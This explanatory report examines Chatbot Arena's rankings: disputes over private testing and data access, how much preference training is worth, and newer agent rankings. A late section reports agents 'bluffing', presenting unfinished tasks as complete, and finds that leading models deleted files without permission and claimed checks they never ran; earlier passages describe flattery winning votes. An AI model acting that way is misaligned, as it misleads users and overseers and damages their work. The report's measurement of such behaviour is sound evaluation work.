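Every arena battle also produces data that a developer can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated from battle counts that Google had received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open models together had received 8.9%. LMArena replied that the share for open models was 40.9%, and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but which are not fully open. The paper lists those models separately, at 29.7%. Adding the two figures gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's own, so this part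 of the dispute is mostly about what counts as open. In its reply, LMArena did not challenge the figures for Google and OpenAI.

The shares were unequal partly because a company with more versions on the site receives more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. The site also showed some models much more often than others. One model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

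Companies that run their own models also see every prompt the site sends them. Other developers had to rely on public releases or ask LMArena for data on their models, and LMArena shared at most 20% of it. Developers collect no data from a model that no longer appears in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though LMArena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement was somewhat more common among open models (88% to 89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

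Recent prompts are useful to developers because some of them come up again. In a sample of 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The mix of prompts also changes. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, so a developer with current data would have known sooner that Russian was becoming more important. Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, which should reduce the benefit of preparing answers to the most common ones.

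### The 112% gain

To test the value of arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the length of training the same and varied only the share of examples that came from arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU (knowledge test) |
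|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, without human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the arena. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and arena rankings, but that correlation is across different models, not versions of one model. If GPT-4o rates some habit of arena answers more highly than people do, the experiment will exaggerate the benefit.

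The experiment also did not use people's votes. All three copies learned by imitating sample answers, so the experiment shows that practice on arena-like conversations helps with arena-like prompts, but not how much the votes themselves would add. Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because large companies have much more arena data and could tune the training more carefully. That argument applies to the size of the gain on ArenaHard and doesn't resolve LMArena's objection.

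After LMArena's reply, Singh and colleagues repeated all four of their main charges at the 2025 NeurIPS conference: hidden testing, unequal access to data, the risk of training too closely for the arena, and unreliable rankings when models disappear. The paper now includes the intervals that LMArena had accused them of omitting from the test with identical copies, and describes the 112% as a gain on ArenaHard.

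### What Arena changed

Cohere's summary for general readers, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), lists five reforms the researchers wanted. The table compares them with Arena's later rules.

| Proposed reform | Arena's later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a version |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the limits of the site's capacity |
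| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
| List every retired model | A public list since June 2025 |

Arena has therefore accepted the demand for a list of retired models and partly met the one about how often it shows each model. In July 2025 it also improved the weighting that stops frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores. It has not accepted the reforms that would end private selection. Yang and Chen suggest a milder reform, in which the site would publish how many versions each developer tested and keep a record showing that the developer had fixed the list of versions before seeing any results. Readers could then judge whether a lead was large enough to remain after accounting for the selection.

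Arena has become less open with its data than it said it would be. In May 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from that July, with the models' names but not necessarily the conversations. By April 2026 its policy was to share only "a fraction of the data". Fradkin and colleagues combined two public collections that include conversations. Together these contain about 240,000 votes, less than 3% of the number behind the text ranking of November 2026.

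### Practising for the test

Training on arena data can resemble either seeing an exam paper in advance or practising on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, calls the first training on the test set and the second training on the test task. The first is cheating, because the score then reflects memory, but the second may be a legitimate way to improve a model. If the aim is to give people answers they like, a developer has good reason to learn from as many of their choices as it can.

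Arena visitors mostly write new prompts, so training on old ones is mostly practice for the test. But some prompts are repeated, and a developer that has already seen those has seen part of the test in advance.

Dominguez-Olmedo argues that practice makes a ranking unfair only when some developers can do much more of it than others. He thinks a cap on how much data each company may collect would not fix that, because companies with large collections would keep them and rich ones could buy similar data elsewhere. He proposes that Arena release all its data, so that every developer can practise on the same material. Any extra data a rich company bought would then add little, because the shared collection would already be large. This fits the diminishing returns found in the experiments on over-optimisation.

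The proposal would help small developers and academic researchers, who have few large collections of real preferences. But Arena could publish conversations only from users who had agreed, and would have to remove personal details first. It would also give away data related to what it now sells to AI companies. And if every developer trained on all the prompts, common questions would become useless as a test unless Arena filtered them out.

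Equal access would make the contest fairer, but the winner would still be the chatbot that arena visitors like best. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this, and he thinks that if fairness were no longer in dispute, people would have to ask how much they care about that result.

### Better for everyone, or only for the arena?

Training on arena votes should help people who never visit the site when they want the same things as its visitors and the visitors can tell which answer provides them. For example, people who ask for a story in French want it in French whether or not they use the arena, so a chatbot that learns this from arena votes will be better for non-visitors too.

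The benefit is less likely to carry over when the prompts or tastes are peculiar to the site. Singh and colleagues note that its visitors are disproportionately software developers and like puzzles such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". In one collection of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so training on its votes could do little to improve how a chatbot reads a long contract. And a chatbot trained on votes from visitors who dislike refusals would help with harmful requests more often, which would raise its score but make it worse for other people.

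Singh and colleagues see a warning in their own experiment, because the copies trained on arena data did no better on MMLU. That is weak evidence of a narrow gain, since practising conversation should not be expected to add much knowledge. MMLU scores also barely moved across several releases of Meta's companion characters, while people's use of them rose sharply. Scores would stay flat whether the training had taught the model tricks for the arena or made it more pleasant and useful to everyone.

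A better experiment would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learned from arena votes, and show both to people who do not use the site. These people would ask their own questions and pick the answer they preferred without knowing which copy wrote it, while experts checked the answers for errors. If the copy trained on votes won by as much as it did on the arena, and made no more mistakes than the other copy, the improvement would be general. If it won only on the arena, the developer would have learned what pleases arena visitors.

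Even if arena visitors have the same tastes as everyone else, competing for their votes can lead developers to neglect minority tastes. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking by plain win rate can push developers to make similar products, while some weighted win rates can encourage them to specialise. Suppose 73% of readers prefer rhyming poems, and every chatbot already writes them. A new chatbot that also rhymes will win about half its votes against an equally good rival, but one that writes unrhymed poems will win only 27%. A developer who wants a high rank will therefore choose rhyme, leaving 27% of readers without a chatbot that writes what they like.

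## Do arena rankings understate or overstate the value of preference data?

Arena rankings probably understate how much preference training has made people like chatbots in general, but they can overstate what it achieved for a developer that trained its chatbot to appeal to arena visitors. Both errors are possible because rankings compare finished chatbots without including versions that lack preference training, so they don't measure what that training contributed. Nobody has measured the net error, though the sizes of a few separate effects are roughly known.

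### Why a shared gain disappears

Let $b$ be the arena score a chatbot would have without preference training, and $g$ the points that the training adds. The gap between chatbots A and B is

$$s_A - s_B = (b_A - b_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

and under the Bradley-Terry model the win rate depends only on this gap. Suppose preference training adds 100 points to every model. Then $g_A - g_B$ is zero, and two chatbots that would have been 18 points apart are still 18 points apart. The stronger one wins 52.6% of votes either way. Yet each of them would beat its own untrained version 64% of the time.

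If preference data improves two chatbots by different amounts, the ranking shows only the difference. If they start level and gain 120 and 100 points, they end up 20 points apart, which looks like a small return on a lot of expensive data. It is just as easy to overstate the data's value, because a 20-point lead may come entirely from a better starting model.

A gain shared by every chatbot still benefits users, because they get a chatbot they like better whichever one they choose. Developers also can't safely skip the training. Without those 100 points, the leader in November 2026 would have dropped to 1,427, which is 74 points below tenth place.

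One comparison for the 100-point figure comes from 2022, when OpenAI's annotators preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on written answers by a margin worth about 176 points. But those were one company's annotators, and preference data may improve today's starting models less, so the present size of this effect is unknown. Its direction is clear as long as the leading developers all gain something from preference data.

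### What older models can reveal

The gain cancels completely only if every model in the pool has it. If an old model without preference training stays at 1,300 while newer ones gain 100 points, their lead over it grows by 100 points. Arena scores did rise in this way. The average model of August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 220 points.

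But that figure covers all progress over those fifteen months, including larger models and better training text, and nobody can say how much of it came from preference data. The old models are also a poor baseline. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF before the site opened, so some of the earliest entries already had part of the gain. Once a model stops appearing in battles, its score depends on the prompts and tastes of people who voted years ago.

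A clean test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in preference training. A developer could enter both in an arena under code names. If the preference-trained copy won 64% of 1,000 head-to-head votes, the 95% interval for its win rate would be 61% to 67%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 78 to 123 rating points. Developers who test unreleased versions may already have such figures, but they have no obligation to publish them.

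Arena has done something similar with image generators, reporting in October 2026 that further training on 5 million of its votes had moved the image model FLUX.2-dev up to second place in its live ranking. This is unusually direct evidence that human preference data can raise an arena rank. However, the training also used rewards based on explicit criteria, so the votes don't account for all of the improvement. Visitors to the same site both supplied the votes and judged the result, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much other people would like the images.

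### Credit that style control removes

Preference training changes a chatbot's style, and style control removes part of the effect of that change from the score. LMSYS's 2024 estimate put the effect of one extra unit of length at about 43 points. If preference training raised a chatbot's score by 100 points in actual votes and made its answers one unit longer than its rivals', the gain after adjustment would be only 57 points. Its expected win rate against the version without preference training would fall from 64% to 58%.

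The lower figure understates the value of the training only if the extra length made the answers better.

Style control adjusts for style differences between two answers, so it does little when both chatbots have learned the same style, because the benefit of that style already cancels out. It matters more for a chatbot whose answers look different from its rivals', and it doesn't adjust for other learned qualities such as humour. LMSYS's weight gives the size of the adjustment for a given difference in length, but no one has published how much of the length or formatting of current chatbots' answers comes from preference data.

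### One vote and thirty conversations

An arena vote often follows a single exchange, but people decide whether to keep using a chatbot after many conversations. Rare failures can matter much more to that decision than to a vote.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, except that 1% of the first one's conversations and 2% of the second's go so badly that the user gives up on the chatbot. After 30 conversations, the first would keep 74% of its users and the second 55%. In an arena, the extra failures would lower the second chatbot's win rate by only about half a percentage point, even if every failure lost the vote. That would lower its arena score by about 3.5 points, which is less than the margin of error on most of the leading models' scores. A failure that the user discovers only after voting, such as a wrong tax figure, may not lose the vote at all.

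These numbers are invented, but Chai's experiment gives some reason to take the example seriously, since avoiding replies that people wanted to replace increased retention far more than conversation length. Single votes will understate the value of preference data for retention if the data mainly prevents bad experiences, and overstate it if the data teaches a chatbot to make bad answers look good.

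Many conversations also end without a vote. Arena's totals for June 2026 work out to about one vote for every 8.5 conversations. Many of the conversations without votes were direct chats in which nobody had asked for a comparison. But the ranking also stays the same whether a visitor leaves without voting because she is irritated or because her problem is solved.

### What an average hides

A ranking also averages over prompts, which can hide some of the value in the votes. Suppose chatbot A wins 70% of votes on creative writing, chatbot B wins 70% on programming, and each kind of prompt makes up half the total, so they tie overall. A system that sent each prompt to the better chatbot would tie with A on creative writing and beat it 70% of the time on programming. Its overall win rate against A would be 60%, equal to a lead of about 70 points, without further training of either chatbot.

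Arena sells a router, Max, that chooses a model for each request and, according to the company, uses more than 5 million votes to do so. Arena reported in October that a version for agents matched the best models at 37% lower cost. It did not compare Max with a router built without votes, so the saving can't be credited to preference data alone. Still, a company can profit from knowing what people prefer even if that knowledge never raises any single model's score.

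### When the gain looks too large

Surge AI lists padding, heavy formatting, emojis and flattery as the fastest ways to climb the ranking. It quotes a critic who says that teams focused on the ranking have been getting "better LM Arena models" instead of better models overall. Style control now reduces the reward for padding and formatting, but it does not remove the reward for flattery.

Flattery and training on arena prompts make rankings overstate the value of preference data in different ways. When a chatbot wins a vote by flattering a visitor, the vote accurately reflects what she prefers, but not what is good for her. Training on arena prompts can make a ranking misleading about what people outside the arena prefer.

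Arena rankings may overstate the value of preference data because of flattery and arena-specific training, but the size of the overstatement is unknown. In HUMAINE, a one-standard-deviation increase in sycophancy was worth about 20 points after adjusting for the models' strength. HUMAINE recruited its participants, so the figure may be higher or lower among arena visitors. A version of Llama 4 tuned for human preference ranked 30 places above the released version, but nobody tested both versions on people who don't use the arena.

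### Votes cast during other work

Collecting votes inside products that people already use is one way to test whether arena preferences hold elsewhere. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for programmers, and some of its team had also worked on Chatbot Arena. Its free extension for the code editor VS Code showed two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers pressed a key to accept one, which inserted the code into their file and counted as a vote.

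Users who vote on a code suggestion have to work with the code afterwards, so their choice has consequences for them. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, taking a median of seven seconds per vote. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for every vote, and people who ignored both suggestions had no effect on the ranking.

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with others using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with the main arena's coding category, 0.48 with its general ranking, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. Preferences expressed in a chat window therefore seem to carry over partly to an editor. But the comparison covers at most ten models, so the 95% interval around 0.62 is wide, from about zero to 0.9.

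Chi and colleagues think the difference from the benchmarks probably means that human feedback captures something the benchmarks miss. But the tasks also differed. Programmers using the extension often wanted code to fill a gap in an existing file, whereas only 2.6% of coding prompts in the main arena asked for that, and coding benchmarks often use competition problems. Several chat models were so bad at filling gaps that the team had to work around their formatting errors. On a separate test, the workaround raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 7.4% to 49%. A model could therefore rank higher or lower because of how well it worked in the editor, regardless of what its developers had learned from preference data.

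The extension also waited for both suggestions before showing either, so a model's speed didn't affect the choice between them. This makes the comparison of code fairer. But in an ordinary editor, a programmer might well give up on the slower model, and Chi and colleagues found that people accepted suggestions less often when they had to wait longer.

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a larger scale, from two apps with 46,611 active users. At random points in a conversation, an app showed answers from several models and asked the user to choose one. The system covered at least 49 models, and 501,003 pairwise comparisons remained after filtering. These may represent far fewer separate decisions, because a user who picks one answer out of four produces three comparisons.

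Inclusion Arena mostly compares models with similar scores, which helps to put them in order. Wang and colleagues report that its results are more transitive than those from general crowdsourced data, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. One score per model therefore describes its users' choices better. Perhaps people who come to an app for one purpose judge answers by more consistent standards than visitors who ask about anything. But the scores again come from the Bradley-Terry model, so, as on the main site, they would not show a gain shared by every model.

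### Agents judged by how the work goes

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It has no pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and watches how the work goes. The first version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
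- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's effect by comparing its average outcome $\bar Y_m$ with the average across all $M$ models:

$$\text{net improvement} = \bar Y_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \bar Y_k$$

It then averages the results for the different signals. The ranking has the main strength of an A/B test, random assignment, and the sessions are closer to ordinary work than a vote on one answer is. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, more than a quarter of them writing or debugging code, and users downloaded over 50,000 files.

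The agent ranking separated models that were almost tied in chat. In mid-June, *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) listed GPT-5.5-high at 1,506 points for text and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,505. In its first agent ranking, Arena put GPT 5.5 (High) at +10.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at +1.4%. The gap was already partly visible in the text arena's coding category, where GPT-5.5-high led by 30 points, but a lead of that size means winning only 54% of votes.

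Shared gains cancel in this formula too, so if every agent becomes five percentage points more successful, every net improvement stays the same. GPT 5.5 (High) had slipped to +7.7% by 13 August, when Arena (2026) had 49 models and 1.79 million sessions. Arena had added several stronger models by then, so the average had probably risen while GPT 5.5 stayed as good as before. Arena's users may also have brought harder tasks.

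By November, models ranked very differently as agents than in chat. The table compares the text ranking of 22 November with Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of the same date, which covered 69 models and used 1,064,228 agent sessions. For the index, the table uses each model's best setting.

| Model | Text rank | Text score | Coding Index rank | Coding Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 | 7 | 1,291 |
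| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 | Below 15 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1,513 | 4 | 1,327 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 | 1 | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1,503 | Below 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1,501 | Below 15 | – |

Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 24 points in chat but trailed it by 196 in the Coding Index. Points on the two scales may not be comparable, and some of the difference comes from settings. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 65 points higher on its maximum setting than on its high one. Even so, someone choosing a programming agent would learn little from the top of the text ranking.

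Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 158 points in the full index, although it scored slightly lower on finishing tasks, with 1,338 to Sonnet's 1,346. Its lead must therefore come from the other signals, which cover praise and complaints, the need for corrections, and reliability with commands. Some of those depend on how people react to working with the agent. That fits the idea that users value more than a finished task, but it can't show whether preference data produced the qualities they valued.

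Signals like these depend heavily on how they are defined. Arena's original measure of corrections credited agents for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena changed this measure in September. In October it replaced the measure of recovery from failed commands with one of failures per command, and many models moved in the rankings. A language model now decides which commands failed. Arena's own research found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, so it is worth checking whether this judge also favours its own developer's agents.

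### Praise for work that was never done

Arena noticed that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't check may mark the task a success. Chatbots can similarly win votes with confident wrong answers, but an agent may also have changed the user's files.

In October Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which directly measures whether agents take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have completed a task. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

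The leaders in the agent ranking were again different from those in text chat. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Six weeks later, OpenAI had no model in the top 15 for text. This comparison suggests that winning votes in chat and behaving reliably as an agent are separate achievements, though the models and dates don't match closely enough to measure how far the two rankings disagree.

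The index could detect the kind of difference that votes miss. Ninety thousand sessions come to about 3,300 per model. If one agent failed seriously in 1% of sessions and another in 2%, samples of that size would usually be enough to tell them apart, whereas the same failures would move a chat score by only a few points. Each model's failure rate is also measured on its own, not relative to the others, so outsiders could see an improvement shared by every model if the rates were published along with the ranks.

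### Do higher scores mean more use?

There appears to be no public study linking arena scores to retention or market share. Market share would be a weak test anyway, because people's choice of chatbot also depends on price, brand, and which one came with their phone. Few of these factors affect votes on a free site that hides the models' names.

Price alone can lead people to buy an agent other than the best-rated one. In the Coding Index, the median task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Gemini 4 Carbon. A programmer who paid for each task might admire Fable 5.2's work but still use Carbon for most tasks.

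Retention would be a better test, and Arena is well placed to run it because it already assigns agents at random. It could record which model each first-time Agent Mode user got and count how many returned within a week. The comparison would have to use only first sessions, since returning users get a new random model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 30% to 31%, Arena would need about 33,000 new users per model. It recorded 128,244 sessions in one week in June, across all models and including returning users, so a test of four or five models might take a few months. If those models also had text scores, the results would give a first indication of whether people return more often to the chatbots that win more votes.
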